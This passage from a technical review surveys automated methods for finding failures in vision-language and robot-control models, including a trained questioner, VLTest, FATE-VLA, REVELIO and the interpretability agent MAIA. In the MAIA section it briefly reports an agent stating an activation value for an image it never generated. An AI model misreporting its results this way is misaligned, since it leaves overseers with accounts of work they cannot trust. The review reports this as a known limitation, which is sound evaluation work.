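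The advantage in breadth is much less consistent. The 131 skills came from one pairing, the smallest questioner against the smallest target model. With the 7B questioner, expert iteration covered more skills against two of the three target models. The headline comparison is therefore a weak basis for choosing between the methods for breadth.

A larger questioner found more failures in every target model, with a gain of nearly 10 percentage points on both of the larger ones. Jain and colleagues conclude that failures become rarer as the target model gets larger, but the evidence for this is mixed. The 7B questioner did better against the 7B target model than against the 3B one, and the clear drop comes with Qwen3-VL-8B, which is barely larger than the 7B model but is from a newer generation. Better training could easily account for more of that drop than the extra billion parameters.

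When the questioner asked four questions per image during training instead of one, the number of skills it covered rose from 71 to 153, because after the obvious question it had to ask about something else. The failure rate fell from 49.41% to 42.79%, so asking four questions would look worse than asking one if the failure rate were the only measure.

Some weaknesses seemed to be common to all three target models. Each failed 55% to 60% of questions about logos and 51% to 69% of questions about traffic signs. Other weaknesses were specific to one model. The 3B model failed more than 55% of questions involving negation, such as asking what isn't in the picture, while the 8B model failed fewer than 8%. However, each target model had its own trained questioner, so the three models answered different questions in each category. The 8B model failed more questions needing specialised knowledge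 than the 7B model, 50.0% against 40.9%, but its questioner may just have written harder ones. Giving all three models the same set of discovered questions would settle this. It would take little compute, since most of the compute goes into training the questioner. That training has to be repeated for every new target model, whereas an agent like MAIA doesn't need it.

### Searches on stronger models

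All these target models are small, and Jain and colleagues leave large commercial ones to future work. Other teams have since searched stronger models for failures, but with tighter limits on the questions they could use.

In *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to make models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 series and Google's Gemini 3, hallucinate, meaning give fluent answers that the image or known facts don't support. Their search starts with 2,170 image questions with annotator-written answers and applies changes from a prepared list. For instance, it can add irrelevant text or a false appeal to authority to the prompt, and distracting backgrounds or extra pictures to the image. Either a hand-designed rule or a model trained by reinforcement learning picks the changes and their strength based on the hallucinations found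 so far.

Hallucination rates rose considerably under this treatment, and the trained search found hallucinations more efficiently than the hand-designed one. Because the search changes the images as well as the text, it covers cases that Jain and colleagues' questioner can't. But the changes made the average prompt about 17 times longer. If a model fails after pages of irrelevant text, that weakness is worth knowing about, but it may have nothing to do with vision. Changing only the image and keeping the original prompt would help separate vision failures from those caused by the added text.

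Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Interpretable Failure Modes of VLMs*, went back to hypotheses that people can read. Their system, REVELIO, describes a failure as a combination of concepts, such as a nearby pedestrian and bad weather, under which the target model consistently goes wrong. There are far too many combinations to test them all, so REVELIO searches in two ways. A beam search keeps a few of the worst combinations, extends them and repeats, favoring variety so that they aren't all versions of one failure. The other search fits a statistical model that predicts the failure rates of untested combinations. It draws one set of predictions at random from those that fit the results so far and tests the combination with the highest predicted failure rate. Because the draw is random, the search sometimes tests combinations whose failure rates are still very uncertain.

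In driving scenes, state-of-the-art VLMs overlooked major obstructions and recommended actions that would have caused crashes in simulation. In indoor robotics, they either missed hazards or raised false alarms. Like PromptAttack, REVELIO can't discover a weakness that nobody thought to include, whereas a free-form questioner might find one by chance. But each REVELIO finding is already a description of when the model fails, so a developer can build new scenes that match it and measure the failure rate on them, without working out what a few hundred questions have in common.

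## VLTest and FATE-VLA: automated search without stated hypotheses

REVELIO describes failures in words, but software-testing tools often just collect the inputs that fail. They represent each test as a few numbers or make controlled changes to an existing input. Two systems from 2026 apply this approach to models that take images and text. FATE-VLA looks for scenes in which a robot fails, and VLTest looks for harmless changes to an image and its text that together produce a wrong answer.

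### FATE-VLA: predicting which scenes will fail

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "pick up the apple", and outputs movements for a robot. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these models in a simulator. Each test is a scene with an object for the robot to pick up. The scene's description consists of the object's type (one of seven, including a can, a carrot and a sponge), position and orientation. The model passes if the robot grasps and lifts the object.

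Testing a scene requires running a large model repeatedly as the robot moves, so FATE-VLA uses a surrogate, a small model that predicts a test's result without running it. Its main surrogate is a random forest, which averages the predictions of 150 decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the scene, such as whether the object is a sponge or whether it is close to the robot.

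The search keeps one archive of all the scenes it has run, with their results, and another of the scenes that failed. It works as follows:

1. Generate a batch of random scenes and run the one whose nearest earlier scene is furthest away. Repeat until the results include at least one success and one failure.
2. Train the forest on all the results so far.
3. Generate new candidates, some near earlier failures and some anywhere in the workspace.
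4. Score each candidate and run the one with the highest score.
5. Add the result to the archives and return to step 2.

The score is

$$\text{score} = \alpha\,p + (1-\alpha)\,d$$

where $p$ is the forest's estimate of the probability of failure. The distance to the nearest earlier scene is $d$, rescaled so that the most familiar candidate gets 0 and the least familiar gets 1. For test $i$ out of $N$, the weight $\alpha$ is $i/N$, up to a maximum of 0.85. The search therefore favours unfamiliar scenes early on and likely failures later. Here are three made-up candidates, scored at different points in a search of 200 tests:

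| Candidate | $p$ | $d$ | Test 20 ($\alpha$ = 0.1) | Test 100 ($\alpha$ = 0.5) | Test 180 ($\alpha$ = 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can, close to earlier failures | 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.45 | **0.77** |
| Sponge, in a partly explored area | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.61 | **0.65** | 0.69 |
| Apple, in an unexplored corner | 0.2 | 1 | **0.92** | 0.60 | 0.32 |

At test 100, the search runs the sponge scene. If the robot drops the sponge, the scene goes into both archives. The retrained forest will then probably predict more failures for similar scenes, and some of the next candidates will lie near the sponge scene.

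The distance measure is a weak point because it combines positions with object types. Types such as "carrot" and "spoon" have no natural distance between them, so which scenes count as unfamiliar depends partly on how the tester encodes object types as numbers.

Kanwal and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, which sorts the candidates from least to most familiar and runs the first one that the surrogate predicts will fail. They compared both rules with random scenes and with a diversity-only search that uses step 1 throughout. Each method got 200 scenes per run and ten runs per model. The table gives the median failure rates:

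| Target model | Random | Diversity only | Forest, sorted | Forest, weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% | 59.6% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% | 62.8% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 68.8% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA-7b | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.0% | 97.5% |

OpenVLA fails almost everywhere, so finding its failures doesn't require a clever search. On the other three models, the forest raised the failure rate by 15 to 30 percentage points over random testing, while diversity alone raised it by at most 1.5, so the gain came from predicting failures. This is good evidence that the failures follow a pattern, because the forest's only inputs are the object, its position and its orientation. If failures were unrelated to these, the forest couldn't have beaten random testing.

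The 65.3% for GR00T-N1.6 isn't an estimate of how often the model fails in use, because the search picks scenes predicted to fail. For objects placed at random, 35.6% is the better estimate. The search also runs each scene only once, and these models can behave differently on a second attempt, so some of the failures may be due to chance. Rerunning the failing scenes a few times would help identify those.

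The evidence that the search finds more varied failures is weaker. On GR00T-N1.6, random testing found about 71 failures per run and the sorted forest about 131, but Kanwal and colleagues found that the share of the workspace covered by failing runs rose only from 78% to 83%. All runs, failing or not, covered about 86% with either method, so this measure had little room to rise. The sorted forest also found failures on fewer kinds of object, about six of the seven, while the weighted score found them on nearly all seven.

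### VLTest: four matched cells

A VLM's answer depends on both an image and a text, and some failures appear only when both change. Duan, Lin and Yang (2026), in *VLTEST*, test for such failures with four matched inputs, which they call cells: the original pair, the pair with only the image changed, the pair with only the text changed, and the pair with both changed. In one example, the image change shifts the shading of some donuts, and the text change turns "What color are the donuts?" into "Which color do these donuts have?" The model answered:

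| | Original question | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | brown | brown |
| Changed image | brown | yellow |

Without the three "brown" cells, a tester couldn't tell whether the shading, the wording or the combination had caused the failure. The model answers correctly when either change is made alone, so only the combination produces the wrong answer. *Causal Testing* (2018) applies similar logic to ordinary software. If two inputs differ in one entry and only one of them crashes the program, that is evidence that the entry causes the crash. Agents such as MAIA rely on the same idea when they edit a single attribute of an image.

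VLTest changes images with VQGAN, a model that represents a picture as a grid of 1,024 cells, each holding one of 8,192 "visual words". VLTest replaces the picture's 15 most common visual words with others and rebuilds the image. Rebuilding can itself alter colours or small details, so Duan and colleagues use rebuilt copies for the images marked "original" in the table. This way, rebuilding doesn't add another difference between the table's entries. For the text, VLTest paraphrases the sentence, swaps some words and keeps the versions closest in meaning.

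VLTest starts only from inputs that the target model answers correctly, which Duan and colleagues call seeds. Filters remove variants of each seed that probably change the correct answer. For each seed, VLTest runs up to 500 image variants and 500 text variants separately, then up to 1,000 pairs made from them.

Another VLM, Llama 4 Maverick, judges the apparent failures. It first decides, without seeing the target model's output, whether the correct answer is still the same, and then whether the output is wrong. A joint failure counts only if the judge also finds that the target model answered correctly under each change alone.

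Duan and colleagues tested eight VLMs on three tasks: matching captions to images, checking statements about pairs of images, and answering questions. In the main experiment, which covered four of the models, the judge confirmed 81.7% of the apparent failures. In most of the rest, the correct answer had changed. Graduate students checked samples of the confirmed failures and agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of them, depending on the task and the kind of failure. The samples were small, so these figures could be off by about ten points.

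The four-cell check rejected 22.5% of the apparent joint failures. Checking the joint input alone accounted for 19.7 points of this, and checking the two single changes added only 2.8. But VLTest had already used the single-change results to choose its pairs, and it tested only pairs in which the model had answered acceptably after each single change. When Duan and colleagues took the pairs in plain order, the model already got at least one of the single changes wrong in 14.8% of them.

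In 8.3% of the apparent joint failures, each change preserved the correct answer but the two together altered it. For example, an image edit might make a blue tennis court slightly greener, and a caption rewrite might turn "blue" into "bright blue". The caption could remain true after either change alone but be false after both. A tester who checked the changes only separately would wrongly count this as a model failure.

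### When two changes simply add up

A failure that needs both changes doesn't prove that the changes interact. Each could push the model some of the way towards a wrong answer. Duan and colleagues separate the two cases using the margin $m$, the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the wrong answer it eventually gave. If the effects just add up, the margin with both changes should be

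$$\tilde{m}_{\text{both}} = m_{\text{image}} + m_{\text{text}} - m_{\text{original}}$$

Suppose the margin is 3 on the original pair, 1 with only the new image and 1.5 with only the new text. The predicted margin with both changes is 1 + 1.5 − 3 = −0.5, so the sum of their separate effects is enough to explain the failure. If the margins with single changes were both 2, the prediction would be +1, and a failure would mean that the two changes together lowered the margin by more than the sum of their separate effects.

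Only 16.5% of the joint failures with usable scores were of this interacting kind. The other 83.5% are still real failures that testing the image and the text separately would miss, but they suggest that the model is somewhat fragile to changes in each. Making it more robust to either kind of change would probably fix many of them.

### Whether results steer the search

In FATE-VLA, every result can change the next scene. VLTest creates its variants in a fixed order regardless of results, and uses results only to order the pairs, testing those whose parts both passed first. This ordering raised the yield from 122 to 142 joint failures per 1,000 joint tests, about the gain one would expect from avoiding pairs with a part that had already failed.

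Two of the methods that Duan and colleagues compared with VLTest do use the target model's scores to guide their changes. SINVAD evolves images to lower the score for the right answer, and TextFooler replaces the words that matter most with synonyms. With the same budget, VLTest found 1.8 to 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as SINVAD when changing only the image, and 2.3 to 2.5 times as many as TextFooler when changing only the text. It found about 1.3 times as many joint failures as pairs built from those two methods' variants.

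The methods make different kinds of change, and VLTest's changes may be bigger, so we can't conclude that steering doesn't help. FATE-VLA provides the better comparison because all its methods choose from the same range of scenes, and steering helped a lot there.

VLTest also found joint failures in general-purpose VLMs, at 112 to 250 per 1,000 joint tests. The two commercial models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now old, and Duan and colleagues tested them on only 38 to 45 seeds per task. The results for these two models show that the method works through a commercial interface, but they do not reliably indicate how often current models fail.

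### What the user receives

A FATE-VLA run on GR00T-N1.6 produces about 130 failing scenes, each listed as an object, a position and an angle. VLTest's main experiment produced 85,390 confirmed joint failures from 600 combinations of seed and model, or about 142 per combination. Neither system describes what the failures have in common. A developer can rerun the failing inputs after every change to the model, but still has to work out which other inputs might also fail.

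As with the trained questioner, the totals are a poor guide to the number of weaknesses. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that they count failing inputs rather than distinct faults. Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023) give the same warning about systems with numerical inputs in *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*.

They sorted 180 joint failures by hand. The largest groups were attaching a property to the wrong thing (52), spatial relations (46) and quantities (34). These categories are useful for describing mistakes, but a developer can't use them to predict which images and questions will cause them.

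In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, Sorokin and Friedl (2026) render car interiors and use a genetic algorithm to alter and recombine the scenes that cause the most errors. The scenes it found had up to ten times the failure rate of random scenes. The output is again a set of failing scenes, but each comes with readable settings such as "seat belt off" and "baby present", so a person can see which settings recur, which could suggest a hypothesis.

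### Turning failures into a hypothesis

A setting that recurs among failures may be just as common among passes, so the two need to be compared. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) does this with a tool called SEDE, which groups failing photographs and then uses a simulator to generate similar images, some that fail and some that pass. A rule-learning program looks for settings that separate them. One rule might be that the model fails when the driver's head is turned more than 60 degrees and the light comes from above 45 degrees. Training on new images that matched the rules raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points.

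A readable rule also lets an expert spot failures that don't matter. Jodat and colleagues learned rules for an aircraft autopilot that was supposed to reach a given altitude. According to one rule, it fails when the nose points down and the throttle is low, which is no fault of the autopilot. They confirmed from the aircraft's handbook that 47 of their 56 rules described conditions like this. Many of the failures in FATE-VLA's scenes could also be unimportant if, say, they occur where the arm can barely reach.

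FATE-VLA already provides most of what is needed for such rules, since its archive contains passes as well as failures. Kanwal and colleagues also tried a single decision tree as the surrogate. A person can read a tree's branches as rules, which is hardly possible with a forest of 150 trees. The search found nearly as many failures with the single tree as with the forest, though they were sometimes less varied. A tester could use the forest during the search and fit a small tree to the archive at the end. If the tree suggested that the robot drops sponges placed close to it, the tester would next run new random scenes with sponges close to the robot, sponges further away and other objects close to it.

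The same team's *VoxelSBFL* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) instead maps where the robot's hand goes. It divides the workspace into small cubes and gives high scores to those the hand enters more often in failed runs than in successful ones. Under one of the 34 formulas the team compared, a cube entered in 30% of failed runs and 5% of successful ones scores 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.05) = 0.86. In 96,000 simulated runs, the best maps ranked a failed run above a successful one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The maps can show a developer which part of a run to watch, but the hand may enter a cube because the attempt has already gone wrong. To form a hypothesis about what the model handles badly, the developer would still need to link the cube back to the object or the camera image.

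VLTest needs an extra step because its visual words have no names. A person or another VLM would have to describe each change in ordinary language, for example "the light on the food is yellower". The prompts that Zhang and colleagues wrote for GH-ESD, which turn captions into hypotheses, could then help turn these descriptions into hypotheses. For the donuts, the hypothesis might be "the model misnames the colour of food when the light is yellowish and the question is worded unusually". A tester could then take new photographs of food, change the light and the wording separately and together, and compare the failure rates for the four combinations.

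## MAIA: an agent that designs its own image experiments

Checking the donut hypothesis requires an experiment that changes the light and the wording separately. Tamar Rott Shaham, Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues at MIT built MAIA, released in 2024, to design such experiments automatically. MAIA is a VLM with a set of software tools. It takes a question in ordinary language about a vision model, such as where the model fails to recognise Labradors, and writes short Python programs to answer it. It receives the results of each program before writing the next, so the loop is closed. Its hypotheses are sentences that a person can read.

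Most of the evidence about MAIA concerns what a single neuron responds to. A neuron is one unit of a network, and for each image it produces a number called its activation. For example, MIT CSAIL shows MAIA testing a neuron that responds to tennis balls. MAIA can study a classifier's score for "Labrador" in the same way, because that score is also one number per image. There is much less evidence that MAIA can find where a model makes mistakes, which is a different task from finding what raises a number.

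### AIA and the FIND benchmark

MAIA's predecessor was the Automated Interpretability Agent (AIA), which worked only with text and numbers. In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) tested it on a benchmark of more than 2,000 small functions with known rules. The agent could run a function on any input but couldn't read its code. One function scored words by how closely they relate to road transport. The agent, running on GPT-4, first tried six everyday words, and only "car" scored high, at 0.98. It tried more words, guessed that the function detected transport, and then compared different kinds of transport. "Bus" scored 0.98 and "motorcycle" 0.95, while "boat" and "helicopter" scored almost nothing. It concluded that the function detects ground transportation vehicles. That is close but too broad, because it includes trains, and the agent had already seen "train" score only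 0.13.

The best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately, partly because it struggled to choose useful first inputs. On functions that detect a concept, GPT-4 scored 56% when it chose every input itself, where guessing would give 33%. It scored 89% when it ran no experiments and only read the function's outputs for ten prepared words, two of them related to the concept. Schwettmann and colleagues explain that the agents tend to begin with simple words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that detects spiders, for example. Letting the agent experiment after reading the prepared words didn't improve on 89%, but it did raise the score from 74% to 92% on functions that look up facts, such as a country's capital. So experiments seem most useful once an agent has good examples to start from.

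### How MAIA runs an experiment

MAIA's original VLM was GPT-4V. One prompt documents the tools, with sample code, and another states the task. In each round GPT-4V lists its hypotheses and writes a program to test them. A Python interpreter runs the program and returns the resulting images and numbers. The programs can call these tools:

| Tool | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Query | The neuron's activation (or a class score) for each image, with the most responsible region highlighted |
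| Dataset examples | The 15 images from ImageNet's validation set with the highest activations |
| Generate | New images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 draws from MAIA's prompts |
| Edit | Pairs of images, before and after an edit by a model called InstructPix2Pix |
| Describe, summarise | Text about one image, or about what several have in common |
| Log | A record of results for later rounds |

MAIA often looks at the dataset examples first, which give it a starting point that AIA lacked when it chose all its own inputs. The log matters because MAIA decides what goes into it and can't use unlogged results later. If MAIA logs only clear results, it loses the ambiguous ones, which may have been reason to doubt its hypothesis.

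The task prompt sensibly tells MAIA to write down several hypotheses, both general and specific, and to keep testing until it has proved or disproved each one. Oddly, it also tells MAIA to update the hypotheses only if the new images produce higher activations than earlier ones. This was presumably meant to keep MAIA from pursuing weak responses, but it could also make MAIA disregard useful evidence. If MAIA's hypothesis is that a neuron detects bow ties, a low activation for a clear picture of a bow tie is important evidence against it, and an agent that followed the instruction literally would ignore that evidence.

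### The bow-tie experiment

MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes how MAIA investigated one neuron. MAIA first retrieved the dataset examples, which showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of their chins and necks. Its three hypotheses were that the neuron responds to facial expressions, to chins, or to neckties. The photographs weren't enough to distinguish between these because a picture of someone in a tie usually shows their face and chin too.

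MAIA then tested each hypothesis separately by generating and editing images. In one experiment, it added a bow tie to a picture of a human face, and the neuron's activation rose. The face and chin were already in the picture, so they can't easily explain the rise, but the necktie hypothesis predicts it. In another, MAIA generated images of a bow tie on a pet and on a child, which tests whether the neuron responds to the tie itself or only to a formally dressed adult.

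This is the same reasoning as in VLTest's matched inputs, except that MAIA picks a change that distinguishes between its current hypotheses. A careful human experimenter would probably add another control to the bow-tie test by putting a scarf or necklace on the same face. If the activation rose just as much, the neuron would be responding to anything worn around the neck.

### Why a second model describes the images

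The tools for describing and summarising images call a new instance of GPT-4V, which isn't given the hypotheses or any earlier results. If MAIA is testing a hypothesis about bow ties, it may interpret a dark smudge under a chin as one. The new instance works without that hypothesis, so its description is a fairer record of what the picture shows. Medical researchers take the same precaution when they have scans read by someone who doesn't know which patients got the drug.

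MAIA's image-description tools use a new instance of the same model to reduce bias, but they offer only limited protection. MAIA selects when to use them, and its developers observed it doing so when earlier hypotheses had failed or when the images were complicated. The risk of bias is arguably greatest when a hypothesis seems to be succeeding, and little then prompts MAIA to get another description. Because the new instance is the same model, it will also tend to make the same mistakes about the same images. It only describes the images and doesn't assess whether there are enough of them to support a conclusion.

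### Descriptions of artificial neurons

The MIT team mainly compared MAIA with MILAN, their earlier captioning model, which was trained on human-written descriptions. MILAN looks at the images that activate a neuron most and writes a description in one pass, without running experiments.

For the first comparison, the team built 85 artificial neurons with known behaviour from an object detector and a model that outlines objects. Some respond to one concept, such as stripes. Some respond to either of two concepts, such as trains or instruments, and others to a concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Judges on Mechanical Turk saw the correct label and two descriptions, and chose the description that matched the label better. They preferred MAIA's to MILAN's in 73% of the comparisons.

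The judges also preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of human experts in 53% of comparisons. The experts, interpretability researchers who wrote programs with the same tools, described only a quarter of the neurons (about 21), and ten judges rated each comparison. The margin of error is therefore at least 7 percentage points, so the result is effectively a tie, which is still impressive. However, the concepts in the artificial set are all simple, because a detector has to recognise them from a word or two. A real neuron may respond to something that is hard to name, such as the wheel-and-spoke pattern that flower petals share with bicycle wheels, and the artificial set contains nothing like that.

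### Descriptions of real neurons

Nobody knows the correct description of a real neuron, so the team tested how well each description predicts the neuron's behaviour on new images. They sampled 100 neurons from each of three networks: ResNet-152, an ImageNet classifier; DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels; and CLIP's image network. The test has four steps:

1. GPT-4 receives the descriptions from MAIA, MILAN and an expert. For each one it writes seven image prompts that should activate the neuron and seven neutral ones, making 42 in all. For "intricate masks", one prompt is a Venetian mask and a neutral one is a red bus.
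2. Another instance of GPT-4 takes each description and picks the seven prompts that fit it best and the seven that fit it least.
3. An image generator draws the pictures.
4. The team measures the neuron's activation on each picture.

If a description is good, the neuron will activate strongly on pictures that fit it and weakly on the others. In a separate test, people read a description and tried to pick, from four sets of real photographs, the set that strongly activated the neuron. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table shows the results of both tests. It includes CLIP-Dissect, another method that runs no experiments and uses CLIP to match a neuron to a phrase.

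| Test and network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation on fitting images, ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.37 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| Activation on fitting images, DINO | 1.03 | 0.44 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| Activation on fitting images, CLIP | 2.79 | 3.36 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
| People choosing correctly, ResNet-152 | 66.0% | – | 78.5% | 85.5% |
| People choosing correctly, DINO | 48.0% | – | 67.4% | 81.2% |
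| People choosing correctly, CLIP | 57.2% | – | 65.2% | 69.6% |

MAIA beat MILAN in every row, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect is much less convincing. On ResNet-152 and CLIP, MAIA and CLIP-Dissect are within 4% of each other, so generating and editing images added very little there. MAIA was far ahead on DINO, but over 90% of that lead comes from a single layer.

MIT CSAIL's claim that MAIA's descriptions were often on par with the experts' is fair for the artificial neurons but a bit generous for the real ones. People who read the experts' descriptions chose correctly more often for all three networks, by 4 to 14 percentage points. I put more weight on this test than on the one with generated pictures because it uses real photographs and doesn't depend on GPT-4 to interpret the descriptions.

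The test with generated pictures would also often miss descriptions that are too narrow, which MAIA is known to write. Suppose a neuron responds to all hats, but MAIA describes it as responding to red hats. Every picture of a red hat will activate the neuron, so the description will do well on the test.

The team also tested MAIA with some of its tools removed. It did worse with only real images or only generated ones than with both, which makes sense because real photographs suggest hypotheses and generated images can distinguish between them. Replacing Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3, a better generator, raised the average activation on fitting images from 3.56 to 4.64 for ResNet-152 and from 3.62 to 4.34 for CLIP. For DINO it fell slightly, from 1.98 to 1.88, but with only about 25 neurons per network, the fall may well be noise. The improvement on the other two networks suggests that poor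 image quality had limited MAIA's performance.

An independent comparison by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, was less favourable to MAIA. They argue that a description should account for a neuron's activations on all images, not just those that activate it most strongly. They used crowdworkers to estimate the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the described concept. Linear Explanations, a method that describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", did best overall on two vision models, ahead of the recent methods based on language models, including MAIA.

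Some of this gap comes from a difference in aims, since MAIA is prompted to find only the concepts that activate a neuron most. But weak responses matter to someone looking for failures. If a neuron that mainly detects snowplows also responds slightly to orange minivans, that response could help cause the classifier to give the wrong answer.

### Choosing features that ignore the background

The best evidence that MAIA can help repair a model comes from an experiment on a dog-breed classifier. The team trained a small ResNet-18 model on Spawrious, a collection of generated pictures of four breeds. In the training pictures, each breed tends to appear against a particular background, such as snow or a beach. The test pictures change the pairings, so a classifier that relies on the background will make mistakes.

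The classifier's last layer has 512 neurons, and the team used a standard statistical method to pick the 50 most informative ones. MAIA examined each of these separately, usually by generating all four breeds in different surroundings. It kept a neuron only if it responded to one breed and did so on every background. It kept 22. The team then trained a simple classifier on those 22 neurons, using the original data with its misleading backgrounds. They compared this with other ways of choosing neurons, including some that used "balanced" data, in which the breeds aren't tied to backgrounds:

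| Neurons used | Data used | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | Original | 0.731 |
| 50 chosen statistically | Original | 0.779 |
| 22 of those 50, at random | Original | 0.705 |
| 22 chosen statistically | Original | 0.757 |
| 22 chosen by MAIA | Original | 0.837 |
| 147 chosen statistically | Balanced | 0.830 |
| 22 chosen statistically | Balanced | 0.865 |

Accuracy rose substantially, from 0.731 to 0.837. Nearly half of the gain came from the statistical method, which cut 512 neurons to 50, and the rest came from MAIA's choice of neurons. Using fewer neurons doesn't explain MAIA's share of the gain, because 22 neurons chosen at random or statistically from the original data did worse than all 50. This result is stronger evidence than the description tests because the final accuracy depends on whether MAIA was right about the neurons, not on how well it worded its conclusions.

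A developer with balanced data wouldn't need MAIA, because the statistical method reached 0.865 with only 320 balanced pictures. Collecting those pictures requires knowing that the background is the problem, so MAIA is most useful to developers who don't yet know this.

The experiment made MAIA's job easier in two ways. The prompt listed the five environments in the data and included an instruction to reject any neuron that depended on something other than the dog, which was a strong hint even without specifying which breed went with which background. The dog pictures also came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and MAIA generated its test images with version 1.5, so its tests probably looked a lot like the classifier's own data. With medical scans or dashcam footage, a neuron might be unaffected by the background in MAIA's generated pictures and still depend on it in real ones.

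### Searching for a classifier's failures

The team also tried MAIA on a problem closer to AdaVision's. They connected the query tool to ResNet-152's score for one ImageNet class and told MAIA to find settings where the score is relatively low even though the object is present, suggesting it look for biases involving gender, ethnicity, context or breed. MIT CSAIL reports that MAIA found the classifier was likely to mislabel black Labrador retrievers. For flagpoles, it found that the classifier behaved the same way across settings. The flagpole result is reassuring because MAIA was prompted to reveal biases, and a less careful agent might have invented one.

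MIT CSAIL calls this work a preliminary demonstration. In their study, the team describes it as exploratory and says it found only broad categories of failure. They give examples for some classes but no failure rates, so a systematic failure on black Labradors is still a hypothesis. A classifier's score could fall from 0.95 on yellow Labradors to 0.70 on black ones while it still labels every image correctly. Some of the fall could also come from the image generator, if its black Labradors look like flat-coated retrievers, which ImageNet treats as a separate class. To test the hypothesis, somebody would need to count the classifier's errors on each color in a few hundred real photographs of black and yellow Labradors.

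The prompt for this task also included an instruction, apparently left over from the prompt about neurons, to update hypotheses only when new images score higher than earlier ones. This is unsuitable for finding failures, which show up as low scores. GPT-4V evidently didn't follow the instruction strictly, since it reported the black Labradors, but the search might have worked better without it.

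Even so, MAIA has abilities that the automated searches lacked. If its pictures of "sunny people" contained no people, as happened with PromptAttack, MAIA could get descriptions of the pictures, notice the problem and write a better prompt. It can also change the picture, which Jain and colleagues' questioner can't do. The published experiments don't establish how often MAIA uses these abilities well when it looks for failures. Measuring this would take something like Metzen and colleagues' planted errors, with MAIA searching a classifier whose weaknesses the tester already knows.

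### Where MAIA goes wrong

The most serious fault that Rott Shaham and colleagues report in MAIA is confirmation bias. In one run, MAIA generated a single underwater picture that activated a neuron more than any of the dataset examples had. It then wrote a description specific to that picture, without checking whether the neuron responds to something more general. The instruction to value higher activations may have encouraged this.

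MAIA also draws conclusions from very few images. This may be partly because most of the code samples in its prompt test one to three images, and language models often imitate the examples in their prompts. When the team replaced GPT-4V with LLaVA-Next or Gemini 1.0 Pro, two weaker VLMs, both often copied the samples outright and generated "a dog standing on the grass" whatever the task. Gemini even reported an activation of 14.21 for a picture of a cat that it had never generated. Current VLMs are far stronger, but anyone who puts a new model into MAIA should compare its stated results with the program's output.

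Other mistakes come from the tools. Stable Diffusion sometimes gives a colour or other attribute to the wrong object, and InstructPix2Pix handles unusual changes poorly, such as replacing a person with a vase. If MAIA tries to remove a bow tie and the editor leaves it in place, the activation stays high, and MAIA may conclude that the neuron doesn't respond to bow ties. The team reduced this problem by telling MAIA to request replacements, such as a plain shirt instead of a bow tie, because the editor handles those better than removals. Getting a description of the edited image before using its score would catch many of the remaining cases.

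Because of these faults, the team says MAIA still needs a person to supervise it, and that its failure to find a problem doesn't mean there is none. The second warning applies to all the systems covered so far, but it is easier to forget with MAIA because its runs end with a confident description in fluent English.

### Later uses and changes

Some later work keeps MAIA's loop but gives the model less freedom. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) criticise MAIA and OpenMAIA, a similar 2025 system, as complex and hard to interpret. Their method for naming neurons keeps a list of concepts, each scored by the neuron's average activation on pictures of it. The list starts with ten ImageNet classes, five that activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. In each round, a small language model reads the list and proposes a new concept, an image generator draws five pictures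 of it, and the concept joins the list with its score.

After ten rounds, the language model proposes a more general concept that covers the three best, and LINE scores that too. In one run it moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting", and the last step can suggest something as broad as "physical exercise". LINE addresses two of MAIA's faults. It can't stop after a single picture that gets a strong response, because the number of rounds is fixed, and the last step counters descriptions that are too narrow. But five pictures per concept is a small sample, and LINE can't edit a picture during the search to find out which part matters.

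Zaigrajew and colleagues tested their descriptions by measuring how often a picture of the named concept activates the neuron more than a control picture does. On ResNet-50, LINE scored 0.97 out of 1, compared with 0.87 for CLIP-Dissect. The main comparison includes two other methods but not MAIA, so it is unclear whether the simpler loop gives better descriptions than MAIA or just uses fewer resources.

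Others have used MAIA with few changes. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses it to label visual concepts for a type of classifier that makes its decisions through named concepts. The paper shortens MAIA's prompt so that locally run VLMs can handle it, and tells MAIA to finish if it hasn't reached a conclusion after 25 rounds. The shortened prompt recommends small experiments, with one to three prompts or edits in each program. This saves memory, but unless the agent repeats its tests over several rounds, it results in the small samples that MAIA's developers had warned about.

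*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) extends the approach to neurons in the monkey visual system. Showing a monkey thousands of custom images would be slow, so the experiments run on a "digital twin", a model trained to predict a real neuron's responses, which can screen millions of images. A hypothesis confirmed on the twin may reflect the twin's errors rather than the neuron's behavior, so the most interesting predictions still need to be tested on the animal.

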